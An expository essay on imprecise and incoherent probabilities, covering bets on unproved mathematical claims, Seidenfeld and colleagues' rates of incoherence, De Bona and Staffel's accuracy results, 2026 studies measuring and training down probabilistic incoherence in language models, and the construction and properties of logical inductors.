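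An agent can use intuitionistic probabilities without being convinced of intuitionistic logic. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, show that averaging classical and intuitionistic probabilities gives intuitionistic ones. If an agent is 95 per cent confident in classical logic and 5 per cent confident in intuitionistic logic, and "φ or not φ" has probability 1 under the first and 0.7 under the second, the agent's overall probability for it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.985.

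### Are the beliefs non-additive, or only the contracts?

Jaffray and Weatherson can agree on the chances of a proof, a refutation and neither, yet price "φ or not φ" at 1 and 0.7 respectively, because they attach different contracts to the sentence. This suggests an objection to the whole argument, because the agent's beliefs about the three outcomes are additive and every price in the table is an expectation under them. The prices of φ and "not φ" fail to sum to 1 only because neither contract pays in one of the outcomes. An agent that buys both contracts, and also a bet on "nobody will ever settle φ" for 0.3, pays 1 in total and is sure to receive 1. Pearl describes a belief function's values as "an ordinary probability of a bona fide event".

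Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, makes a similar point against Weatherson, using a logic in which some sentences have no truth value. The betting argument supports different kinds of probability depending on how the bets treat such sentences. We can vary the bets on φ in the same way. If the seller refunds the price when nobody settles φ, the fair prices are about 0.71 (0.5/0.7) for φ and 0.29 for "not φ". If each bet pays half when nobody settles φ, the prices are 0.65 and 0.35. Both pairs sum to 1, although the agent's opinions have not changed.

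I think this objection succeeds against any argument that goes straight from unpaid bets to non-additive beliefs.

### Waiting for payment

Delay has a similar effect even when a proof or refutation is certain to arrive. Suppose an agent gives φ a probability of 0.7, expects the answer in thirty years and can earn 3 per cent a year elsewhere. A payment of 1 in thirty years is worth about 0.41 today, so the agent will pay 0.29 for a bet on φ and 0.12 for a bet on "not φ". These prices sum to 0.59 less than 1 because of the delay. With Weatherson's interest payments, they return to 0.7 and 0.3.

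Interest doesn't help if the contract has a deadline. An agent might give 0.1 to a proof within ten years and 0.02 to a refutation, so its buying price is 0.1 and its selling price is 0.98. It could have this gap even if it is almost certain that φ is true, because it expects the proof to be hard.

The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows how hard it can be to predict when a proof will appear and how much a bet's outcome depends on its terms. Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). A week earlier, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities around the proof checker Lean have verified the proof, so a bet that pays on verification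 has won, but a bet on the institute's $1 million prize has not. The institute also requires that mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports. At least two years must also pass after publication, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize for it in 2010.

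The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* proposes that the gap between buying and selling prices measures doubt about whether a bet will resolve. That is exactly right for the contracts on φ, but a gap can have other causes, and we can't infer the doubt from it without knowing them. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, shows that two people with different prior beliefs and private information will each set a buying price below their selling price, because each has to consider what the other may know. Selective reporting, which the forum post also discusses, can widen the gap too. If journals published proofs of φ but suppressed refutations, the bet on "not φ" would become worthless and the selling price of φ would rise from 0.8 to 1, even though the agent's opinion of φ hadn't changed.

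### Caring about truth

Pearl asks why anyone should want the probability that the evidence proves A instead of the probability that A is true. An engineer testing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that no other explanation remains. Pearl finds some uses for the probability of a proof. The manager of a building project, for example, may ask how likely it is that shortages will force a change of design. A mathematician who wants a Clay prize also has reason to care about proof.

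Other people need to know whether a conjecture is true, even if no proof ever appears. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a program that searches for solutions by running all possible programs in parallel and checking their answers. If P equals NP, Levin's program finds a solution in polynomial time whenever there is one, even if nobody ever proves that P equals NP. (The running time might still be far too long to be useful.) Someone deciding whether to rely on this program can't treat "nobody will ever settle it" as a third possibility, because under classical logic P either equals NP or doesn't.

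This gives defenders of non-additive beliefs a reply. An agent that cares about truth has to decide how to divide the 0.3 between "true but never settled" and "false but never settled". If it has no idea, its probability for φ could be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. This interval now describes the agent's opinion of φ, not the terms of a contract. In 1993, Jaffray and the economist Peter Wakker showed that belief functions fit exactly this situation, in which an agent has probabilities for part of its information and is completely ignorant about the rest. De Finetti's argument doesn't require the agent to divide the 0.3, because no bettor can collect on a truth that is never settled. Logical induction, by contrast, values a share in φ and a share in "not φ" at 1 together, even if neither ever pays.

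However, the gap now comes from ignorance about φ, as it did for Walley's urns and football matches, and a bounded agent isn't always that ignorant. Suppose φ says that a certain program never stops. If φ is false, the program stops after finitely many steps, and Peano arithmetic can verify this and refute φ. So if Peano arithmetic cannot refute φ, φ is true. An agent that gives 0.5 to "provable", 0.2 to "refutable" and 0.3 to "neither" should therefore give φ a single probability of 0.8. The argument doesn't work for "P is not equal to NP", which has a more complicated logical form, or when the 0.3 includes refutations that exist but that nobody will ever find.

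A proof of what the 10^100th digit of pi is will probably never appear, so a contract that pays if a particular value is proved is worth almost nothing, whichever of the ten values it names. A contract that pays unless that value is refuted is worth almost 1. These are sensible prices for the two contracts, but the interval between them is much too vague as an opinion about the digit, since the agent can give each value a probability of 0.1.

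## Could a reasoner keep single prices and measure its incoherence?

An agent that prices "the sixth decimal of pi is 7" at 0.1 is open to a sure loss. Seidenfeld and colleagues reject most attempts to excuse such an agent, and propose accepting that it is incoherent and measuring how incoherent it is. The agent keeps its single prices, and de Finetti's condition becomes an ideal it can approach.

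De Finetti's test classifies an agent only as coherent or incoherent, so it treats very different agents alike. Rounding coherent probabilities to either ten decimal places or two can expose an agent to a sure loss, but the agent who rounds to two is surely worse off.

Standard statistical practice is also incoherent. Many statisticians fix the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent for every test, then minimise the chance of missing a real effect. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a precise experiment, where this rule leaves an 8.8 per cent chance of a miss, and an imprecise one, where it leaves 81.4 per cent. If a coin toss decides which experiment to run, the overall chance of a miss is 45.1 per cent. Allowing 3 per cent false alarms in the precise experiment and 7 per cent in the imprecise one would keep the overall false alarm rate at 5 per cent but reduce the chance of a miss to 44.9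 per cent. The usual rule is therefore incoherent, but much less so than pricing "rain" and "no rain" at 0.9 each.

### Three ways to scale a loss

The size of a sure loss means little by itself, because the gambler can double it by doubling every stake. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests language models for Dutch books, records only whether a book exists for this reason. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead divide the guaranteed loss by an escrow, a deposit that covers the bets. They define three rates, which differ in whose deposit counts:

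- The rate of loss divides by the most that the agent could lose on each bet, added up over the bets.
- The rate of profit divides by the most that the gambler could lose on each bet, added up in the same way.
- The neutral rate divides by the sum of the stakes, ignoring their signs.

For each rate, the gambler chooses the stakes that make the ratio as large as possible. (Their conditions on escrows also allow totals smaller than the sum, but the sum is the simplest choice.)

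Suppose an agent sets a price of 0.5 on each of three cases, exactly one of which is true. The gambler sells it all three bets for 1.5 and pays back 1, so the agent loses 0.5. The agent could lose 0.5 on each bet, so its escrow is 1.5 and its rate of loss is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The gambler receives 0.5 for each bet and might have to pay 1, so it could also lose 0.5 on each. Its escrow is therefore also 1.5, and its rate of profit is 1/3. The stakes sum to 3, so the neutral rate is 0.5/3 = 1/6.

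The first two rates can differ. Prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 also sum to 1.5 and give a rate of loss of 1/3. But a gambler who wants the best return on its own deposit leaves out the third bet. It sells the first two for a total of 1.3, risking 0.4 on one and 0.3 on the other. It gains at least 0.3, so the rate of profit is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7.

Geometrically, the neutral rate is the smallest amount d such that the agent could become coherent by changing each of its prices by at most d, as Andrews and Sarkar explain in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026). For example, the agent with three prices of 0.5 could lower each by 1/6, to 1/3.

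Only the neutral rate usefully measures incoherence about a single mathematical fact. An agent that pays 0.1 for a bet on the false claim "the sixth decimal is 7" loses everything it risks, so its rate of loss is 1, and the rate would still be 1 at a price of 0.001. The rate of profit is undefined, because it divides by the amount risked by the gambler who sells the bet, which is zero. The neutral rate is 0.1 and falls smoothly to 0 as the price does, so Seidenfeld and colleagues use it to measure failures of logical omniscience.

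### Pricing new gambles from an incoherent position

An agent that already faces a sure loss still has to price new gambles. Suppose its prices p₁, …, pₙ for n exclusive and exhaustive cases sum to q, and a new gamble X pays xᵢ in case i. Seidenfeld and colleagues start from the sum

μ = x₁p₁ + … + xₙpₙ,

which they call a pseudo-expectation. It is the usual formula for an expectation, applied to prices that may not be probabilities. (The sum-of-squares pseudo-expectations of computer science are a different idea.) They prove that the agent's rate of loss will not rise if its price for X stays within these limits:

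- If q = 1, the price must be μ.
- If q > 1, it must lie between μ − (q − 1) × (highest payoff) and μ − (q − 1) × (lowest payoff), and within the range of X's payoffs.
- If q < 1, it must lie between μ + (1 − q)a and μ + (1 − q)b, where a is the average payoff with the highest left out and b is the average with the lowest left out.

Suppose X pays 10, 4 and 0 in the three cases that the agent prices at 0.5. Then μ = 7, and the agent may choose any price from 2 to 7. If it chooses 2, the gambler can buy X from the agent and sell the agent ten bets on the first case and four on the second, for 7 in total. The payoffs cancel and the agent loses 5. Its escrow is 7 for the bets and 8 for the sale of X, so its rate of loss is 5/15, still 1/3. At a price of 1, the rate would be 6/16, which is higher. The pseudo-expectation μ is not always within the limits. For a gamble that pays 1 in every case,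 μ is 1.5 but the only permitted price is 1.

A price within these limits does not raise the rate of loss, but it can raise the neutral rate. For a bet on "case 1 or case 2", μ is 1 and the theorem permits that price. The gambler can then sell the agent this bet and the bet on case 3 for 1.5 in total. The agent loses 0.5 on stakes of 2, so its neutral rate rises from 1/6 to 1/4. Any price from 1/2 to 5/6 would have kept it at 1/6. This is a gap in the theory, because the neutral rate is the one that suits mathematics.

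The theorem also supports a version of Bayes' rule for incoherent agents, as Seidenfeld and colleagues point out. Suppose the players call off a bet on case 3 against case 1 if case 2 is true. An agent with prices of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three cases can price this bet at 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25, as if it were calculating a conditional probability, without raising its rate of loss.

A reasoner with a price for a called-off bet still needs a rule for revising its beliefs when evidence arrives. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, note that the standard updating rule is undefined for an agent whose credences (degrees of belief) are incoherent. They extend a Dutch book argument about plans for updating to derive a property that such a plan should have whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

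### Learning 2/π from random points

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that an incoherent agent can learn by Bayes' rule under favourable conditions. Suppose the agent has opinions about the value of an unknown quantity θ and revises them as independent observations arrive. Its initial opinions may be incoherent, but they must not rule out any value of θ. The probabilities it assigns to the observations given each value of θ must be coherent, and they must differ from one value to another. Then, with probability 1, its opinions concentrate on the true value of θ and its neutral rate falls to 0.

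The observations can be calculations. In the earlier estimate of 2/π, the Statistician's Stooge had to hide from the statistician that the region S was the square inscribed in the circle, but here the statistician may know it. Since θ is then the constant 2/π, any spread of opinion about it is incoherent, and the neutral rate of her price for θ is the distance between that price and 2/π. If she starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, her price is 0.5 and her rate is about 0.137. After n random points, k of them in the square, her price is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The typical error of this price is about 0.48/√n, so after 10,000 points her rate will be around 0.005.

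She can also use the five decimals of pi that she remembers, which put θ between 0.6366183 and 0.6366203. If she spreads her opinion evenly over that range, each possible sixth decimal of pi starts with a probability of about 0.1.

Random points are a very slow way to find the digit, though. θ is only 7 × 10⁻⁸ from the edge of the range in which the sixth decimal is 2. She needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ points before this distance is three times the typical error, and each further decimal takes about a hundred times as many. The frequency in the Stooge's example was within 10⁻¹¹ of 2/π, far closer than a real sample of 10¹⁶ points would normally come. Anyone who knows a standard series for pi can find the digit by hand, but the theorem does not cover that calculation because its steps are not independent random observations.

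### The trouble with 0.5

If the axioms settle a sentence, its only coherent price is its truth value, 0 or 1, so the neutral rate is the distance between the reasoner's price and that value. For several such sentences, the neutral rate is the largest of these distances, because the gambler puts the whole stake on the sentence whose price is furthest from its truth value.

An agent that prices each possible value of the sixth decimal at 0.1 is wrong by 0.9 about the correct value, 2, so its neutral rate is 0.9. An agent that prices each value at 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 about every value, so its neutral rate is 0.5. By this measure, the second agent is more coherent, although its ten prices sum to 5 rather than 1. An agent could therefore limit its rate without doing any mathematics by pricing every sentence at 0.5.

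The order reverses if the possibility space has one case for each value of the digit. The first agent is coherent, with a rate of 0, and the second has a rate of (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4. So the sensible verdict depends on this weaker possibility space, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. The agent can calculate its rate over the weaker space, but it would have to know the digit to calculate its rate over the true cases.

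### Adding a gap between the prices

Seidenfeld and colleagues' 2019 version also allows separate buying and selling prices, so an agent can be both imprecise and somewhat incoherent. For n exclusive and exhaustive cases, let q be the sum of the buying prices and r the sum of the selling prices. The agent faces a sure loss if q > 1, at a rate of (q − 1)/q, or if r < 1, at a rate of (1 − r)/(n − r).

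The agent with three prices of 0.5 could lower its buying prices to 0.4 and raise its selling prices to 0.6. Then q is 1.2, and the agent's rate of loss falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If it lowers its buying prices to 1/3, the sure loss disappears. A gap between buying and selling prices also lowers the neutral rates for bets on a digit of pi. With single prices of 0.1, the neutral rate is 0.1 for the bet on 7 and 0.9 for the bet on 2. If the agent instead buys a bet on any value at 0.02 and sells it at 0.3, these rates fall to 0.02 and 0.7.

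However, widening the gap between buying and selling prices never raises any of the three rates, so they give an agent no reason to stop before it buys everything at 0 and sells everything at 1. The rates also fail to detect prices that are merely too cautious. If A and B are incompatible, buying prices of 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.7 for "A or B" have a rate of 0, although they violate Walley's coherence condition. Seidenfeld and colleagues state their results about new gambles and about learning only for single prices.

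### Is it better to be less incoherent?

A measure of incoherence can guide an agent only if lower values are better in some way. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe cuts a perfect cylinder, but some parts come closer than others and fit better in the machine. If the comparison holds, it answers Lopez-Wild's complaint about careful planners and readers of horoscopes.

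Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* defends the view that rationality comes in degrees. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of the book, uses an unproven theorem to introduce the problem. Most people would understandably give the theorem a credence of 0.5.

In 2017 Staffel and Glauber De Bona proved that an agent always becomes more accurate if it reduces its incoherence by moving its prices in a straight line toward the nearest coherent ones. We can measure inaccuracy by the Brier score, here the sum of the squared differences between the agent's prices and the truth. Whichever case is true, three prices of 0.5 score 0.75, the halfway prices of 5/12 score about 0.69, and the nearest coherent prices, 1/3 each, score about 0.67. The score falls at every step along the line in every case.

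The theorem covers only moves along that line. An agent that changed its prices from 0.5 each to 0, 0 and 1 would become perfectly coherent, but its score would worsen from 0.75 to 2 if either of the first two cases were true. Less incoherent beliefs are therefore not always better. Staffel also points to a practical benefit, since the right small move toward coherence reduces the agent's exposure to Dutch books. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek thinks that Staffel's strategy needs a small change to explain why less incoherent credences are better.

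The choice of measure matters too. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares several measures and favours one Dutch book measure and a corresponding distance measure. For the ten values of the sixth decimal, squared distance from the truth is 0.9 for the agent with prices of 0.1 and 2.5 for the agent with prices of 0.5. This order is sensible, but the neutral rate gives the opposite one.

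For settled mathematics, though, De Bona and Staffel's theorem is not much help. The nearest coherent prices are the truth values, so moving toward them trivially makes the agent more accurate, but the agent cannot tell which prices to raise until it knows the digit.

### Measuring the incoherence of language models

These difficulties are smaller when someone other than the reasoner knows the logical relations between the questions. Several studies in 2026 used such known relations to test language models, which often give inconsistent probabilities for related questions.

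For each of 100 combinations of stock and day, Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that the stock's return on the next trading day would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges. They asked every question in a separate session. Since they had built the list of ranges themselves, a linear program could find the neutral rate, which is the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined, which makes the rate about 0.011.

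The average rate ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores per question between 0.197 and 0.216. Adding a relevant news headline made the forecasts less coherent, and adding irrelevant details could raise the rate about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a low rate doesn't prove skill, because a model that was certain of one absurd outcome would be perfectly coherent.

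In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (July 2026) tested whether a model's confidence obeys particular laws of probability, mainly using Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. One test used two-step factual questions, such as who is married to the director of a certain film. Naming the director leaves only the second step, so the question should be easier. They measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. Confidence was lower on the easier question 31 per cent of the time. When the model stated its confidence in words, this happened only 4.9 per cent of the time, but mainly because its stated confidence was close to certainty on every question.

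The 31 per cent figure may overstate the incoherence. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that the director is someone whose spouse it knows, but the real director is someone whose spouse it doesn't know. It will be confident about the two-step question and unsure about the easier one, yet its beliefs may still fit a single probability distribution. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement among sampled answers may not reflect what the model believes.

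### Training against a trader

If incoherence can be measured without knowing the right answers, developers could train models to reduce it. Andrews proposed this in *Revealed Rationality* (February 2026), without experiments. He would penalise a model by the size of the best Dutch book against its probabilities. He suggests similar penalties for choices that fit no utility function, and for investments under uncertainty that fit no combination of beliefs and utilities. Each penalty is zero whenever the model is coherent in the relevant sense, but the penalty for choices can also be zero in borderline cases where no utility function fits.

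In the September experiments of *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained models against a trader that could combine only a few related claims at a time. Checking small groups of claims takes only polynomial time, unlike the full test for sure loss. The trader bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

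Before training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were close to coherent within one format on most kinds of claim. Across the two formats, the trader's average guaranteed profit per unit of stake ranged from 0.02 to 0.15. Dragonevskiy shows that even a perfect predictor of text could be incoherent across formats. Suppose 70 per cent of formal writers assert a claim but only 30 per cent of informal writers do. A model that has learned this exactly will price the claim at 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one, so a trader can make a guaranteed profit by buying at 0.3 and selling at 0.7.

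In the first training experiment, two of four runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model became coherent by giving answers that no longer tracked the truth. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this failure. In one, the model gave every claim 0.5, and in the other its answers were extreme and mutually consistent but often wrong. The next experiment therefore added a penalty for inaccuracy on claims with known answers. The table shows the remaining guaranteed profit on new claims, averaged over the runs.

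| Training | Claim and negation (median) | Two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The trader accounts for all of the improvement across formats, and the accuracy penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negations. The model's accuracy on new facts was 0.848 with the trader and penalty, against 0.832 with training on facts only. Dragonevskiy found similar effects in Phi-3.5-mini, which is from a different model family. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one of four runs collapsed, but this did not happen in a small follow-up with other settings. Most of that model's answers were also close to certainty before training, so its low incoherence partly reflected overconfidence. All the claims came from templates, and these models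 are far smaller than the leading ones.

None of these studies had a model give an interval. Andrews notes that other theorems would allow a model to be averse to unknown risks, for example by judging each option by the worst of several probability distributions, but his Dutch book penalty is computed from single probabilities. Dragonevskiy restates Walley's condition for avoiding sure loss and leaves its use in training to later work. If a trader looked only for sure losses, the model could answer "between 0 and 1" to every question without penalty. Dragonevskiy would therefore also reward narrow, accurate intervals and add bettors who profit when an interval is narrower than the evidence warrants. The untested conjecture is that the width would then settle at the model's real uncertainty.

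## When does logical induction call beliefs exploitable?

An agent fails de Finetti's test if a losing combination of bets exists, whether or not anyone could find it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) keeps single prices and still tests beliefs by betting, but it limits the opponents. In its theory, logical induction, opponents must be able to find their bets in a reasonable time, and they succeed only if their gains grow without limit over an endless series of days.

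### Prices, proofs and traders

On each day n, a deductive process releases a finite set Dₙ of sentences, including all those from earlier days. For Peano arithmetic, Dₙ could be the set of theorems with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner names a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ, and will buy or sell any number of bets on φ at that price. A program must be able to calculate both the sentences and the prices.

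A trader is a program that writes down a strategy for each day. The strategy lists some sentences φ₁, …, φₖ and gives a formula ξᵢ for the number of bets to buy on each. (A negative number means selling.) The formulas may refer to any prices up to and including today's. If φᵢ also stands for the payoff of a bet on φᵢ, the day's trade is worth

Tₙ = ξ₁[φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)] + … + ξₖ[φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)].

Only efficiently computable traders count, which means the time a trader takes to write its strategy for day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The formulas in the strategy may combine prices and fractions only by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by numbers that are at least 1. These formulas are continuous, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the trade.

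Continuity matters because some sentences are about their own prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 0.5", which resembles the sentence σ that defeats every computable lower prevision. A trader that could buy χ at any price below 0.5 and sell it at any other price would profit whatever price the reasoner set. A continuous trader cannot do this, because between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, there must be one at which it does neither. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices approach 0.5.

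### Plausible worlds and the definition of exploitation

To tell whether a trader is winning, we have to value bets on sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A plausible world may be mathematically impossible. On day 1, the sixth decimal of pi is both 7 and 8 in some plausible worlds, and these stop being plausible only as proofs arrive. Plausible worlds are like Hacking's personally possible cases, except that the deductive process, rather than the agent's own reasoning, determines which ones remain.

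After n days, a trader's holdings have a value W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) in each plausible world W. The trader exploits the prices if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose a reasoner prices "the sixth decimal of pi is 7" at 0.1 every day, and the deductive process refutes the sentence on day 1,000. A trader sells one bet on it each day. Through day 999, the sentence is still true in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost 0.9 on each bet, for a total of 899.1 by day 999. From day 1,000, the sentence is false in every plausible world, so the trader has gained 0.1 on every bet it has sold. The trader exploits the prices because its gains grow without limit while its losses never exceed 899.1. The reasoner's mistake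 was to keep the price at 0.1 after the refutation. If it had dropped the price to 0 on day 1,000, the trader's gains would have stopped at about 100.

Traders can also profit from bets on sentences that are never proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten bets on φ at 0.2 each and ten on ψ at 0.3 each spends 5. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", the twenty bets are together worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

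### The trader that enforces additivity

A simple trader enforces additivity, though the definition does not mention it. Let s be the sum of today's prices for φ and "not φ". The trader buys one bet on each if s is 0.9 or less and none if s is 0.95 or more. In between, it buys 20(0.95 − s) of each, so its purchases vary continuously with s. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so a pair of bets is worth 1 as soon as the trader buys it. The trader gains 1 − s on each pair without waiting for a proof.

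| Day | Price of φ | Price of "not φ" | Sum | Pairs bought | Gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.212 |

If the sum is 0.9 on infinitely many days, the trader gains 0.1 on each of them. Its worth never falls below 0 and eventually passes any limit, so it exploits the prices. A logical inductor's sum can therefore be 0.9 or lower on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any smaller shortfall, and a trader that sells both bets profits similarly from sums above 1. The sum must therefore approach 1. This argument assumes that the reasoner buys and sells each bet at the same price. An agent with separate buying and selling prices could offer to buy the two bets at 0.5 and 0.4 without giving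 this trader a profit.

If two sentences A and B are incompatible, a trader may have to wait before betting against non-additive prices, because both sentences could be true in some plausible world until the deductive process rules this out. After that, a bet on "A or B" is worth the same as a bet on A plus a bet on B in every plausible world. If the reasoner keeps pricing A at 0.3, B at 0.4 and "A or B" at 0.8, a trader can sell it the bet on "A or B", buy the bets on A and B, and gain 0.1 every day.

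### How to build a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, some program produces prices that satisfy the criterion. Their program simulates all the efficiently computable traders and chooses prices at which they can together gain almost nothing.

The logical induction algorithm begins with a list of every pair of a computer program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the kth program for as many steps as the kth polynomial allows. If the output is a valid strategy, the kth trader uses it that day. Otherwise, the kth trader does nothing. Every efficiently computable trader appears in this list.

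Some traders on the list will run up unlimited losses, which could hide the gains of others if the program just added their trades together. The program therefore makes a copy of each trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A copy stops trading permanently if the original trader's worth has fallen to −b or lower in some plausible world. Until then, the program scales down each day's trade just enough to keep the copy's worth from falling below −b. For example, suppose a copy with a budget of 1 has lost 0.4 in some world and today's trade could lose another 1.2 there. The copy has 0.6 left, so the program halves the trade. If a trader's losses always stay below b, the copy with budget b trades exactly as the original does.

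The program then combines the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). Trader k joins on day k, so each day's calculation is finite. The combined trader can lose at most 2, which is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If any trader on the list exploits the prices, one of its copies has unlimited gains. Those gains are still unlimited after being multiplied by the copy's fixed weight, and the other copies lose at most 2 in total, so the combined trader exploits the prices too. The program therefore only has to prevent the combined trader from exploiting the prices.

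To do this, it looks for a fixed point. Let T(p)[φ] be the number of bets on φ that the combined trader would buy if the day's prices were p. Consider a rule that changes the price of each sentence from p(φ) to

p(φ) + T(p)[φ],

or to 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. The rule is continuous because the trader's formulas are. By a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, there are prices that such a rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader can be buying a bet only if its price is already 1, and selling one only if its price is already 0. Neither trade can gain anything in any world. With just one sentence and a trader that buys 0.7 − p bets at price p, the fixed point is 0.7, and the trader buys nothing there.

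The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program tries rational prices until it finds some at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) on day n. These amounts add up to at most 1 over all days. The combined trader therefore does not exploit the prices, and neither does any trader on the list.

The released theorems affect the search for prices only through the traders' budgets. When a proof of φ arrives, the budgets stop counting the worlds in which φ is false. A trader that has bought bets on φ can then make larger trades, because its budget no longer has to cover losing those bets. A trader that has sold bets on φ must still cover its losses, because it loses those bets in all the remaining worlds.

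### What a logical inductor learns

The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If the price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one bet on φ at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 0.2 per cycle and never risking more than 0.4. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices form a probability distribution over the completions of Peano arithmetic. No program can compute such a distribution. A logical inductor's prices approach one, but they don't reveal how close they are. Even for theorems, whose prices converge to 1, no program can calculate, for every theorem and margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1.

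The proof-searching agent, which pays nothing for a bet until it has a proof, also reaches a price of 1 for every theorem in the limit. But a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive, so it can price a bet near 1 while the proof-searching agent still pays nothing for it. Suppose a program always prints 1 but runs for much longer on larger inputs, and let φₙ be "the program prints 1 on input n". φₙ is quick to write down, but proving it means running the program. A trader waits for a day when the price of that day's sentence is below 0.9, buys one bet, holds it until the proof appears, and then repeats. It never risks more than 0.9 and gains at least 0.1 each time. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, at 0.9 or any other threshold below 1, so the price of φₙ on day n must approach 1, however late the proof comes.

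This ability leads a logical inductor to make occasional mistakes. If the program prints 1 for the first trillion inputs and then prints 0 once, the reasoner may well set a price close to 1 for the false sentence that the program prints 1 on that input. Buying the sentence at that price loses money in every completion of arithmetic. The logical induction criterion allows this because one such loss is finite.

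A reasoner learns frequencies when it can find no pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of pi at positions that grow too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time. Suppose that no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a series of these digits in which the frequency of 7 differs from a tenth. Then the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1. If the price kept falling below 0.09, a trader could buy each time it did, collect 1 on about a tenth of its bets, and profit. Savage's gambler needed this price of 0.1 to decide whether to compute a digit.

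The prices are also calibrated, in a qualified sense. Take one sentence for each day, each of which the axioms prove or disprove. Among the sentences priced close to 0.8 on their day, the proportion that are true converges to about 0.8 if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case where the proportion doesn't converge. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of pi decides whether a whole cluster is true or false. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence. But each cluster is at least nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true at the end of any true cluster, and at most 10 per cent are true at the end of any false one. The reasoner's record therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time, although its prices are sensible. Its average error does go to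 0 if its predictions are far enough apart for an efficient program to work out each answer before the next prediction.

Finally, the limiting price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose its price fell towards 0. A trader could buy one bet when the price dropped below 1/2, another when it dropped below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on, spending at most 1 in total for an unlimited number of bets. Since nobody ever refutes the sentence, it is always true in some plausible world, where the trader's worth grows without limit. The theorem does not determine the limiting price. Garrabrant and colleagues add only that it cannot be too close to 0 or 1 if the sentence is simple to specify.

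### Why one day's prices may be incoherent

All these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed in any way on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. A trader could then take a million bets on φ and a million on "not φ" for nothing, and would be a million ahead in every plausible world. The prices still form a logical inductor because this gain is finite and the opportunity does not recur.

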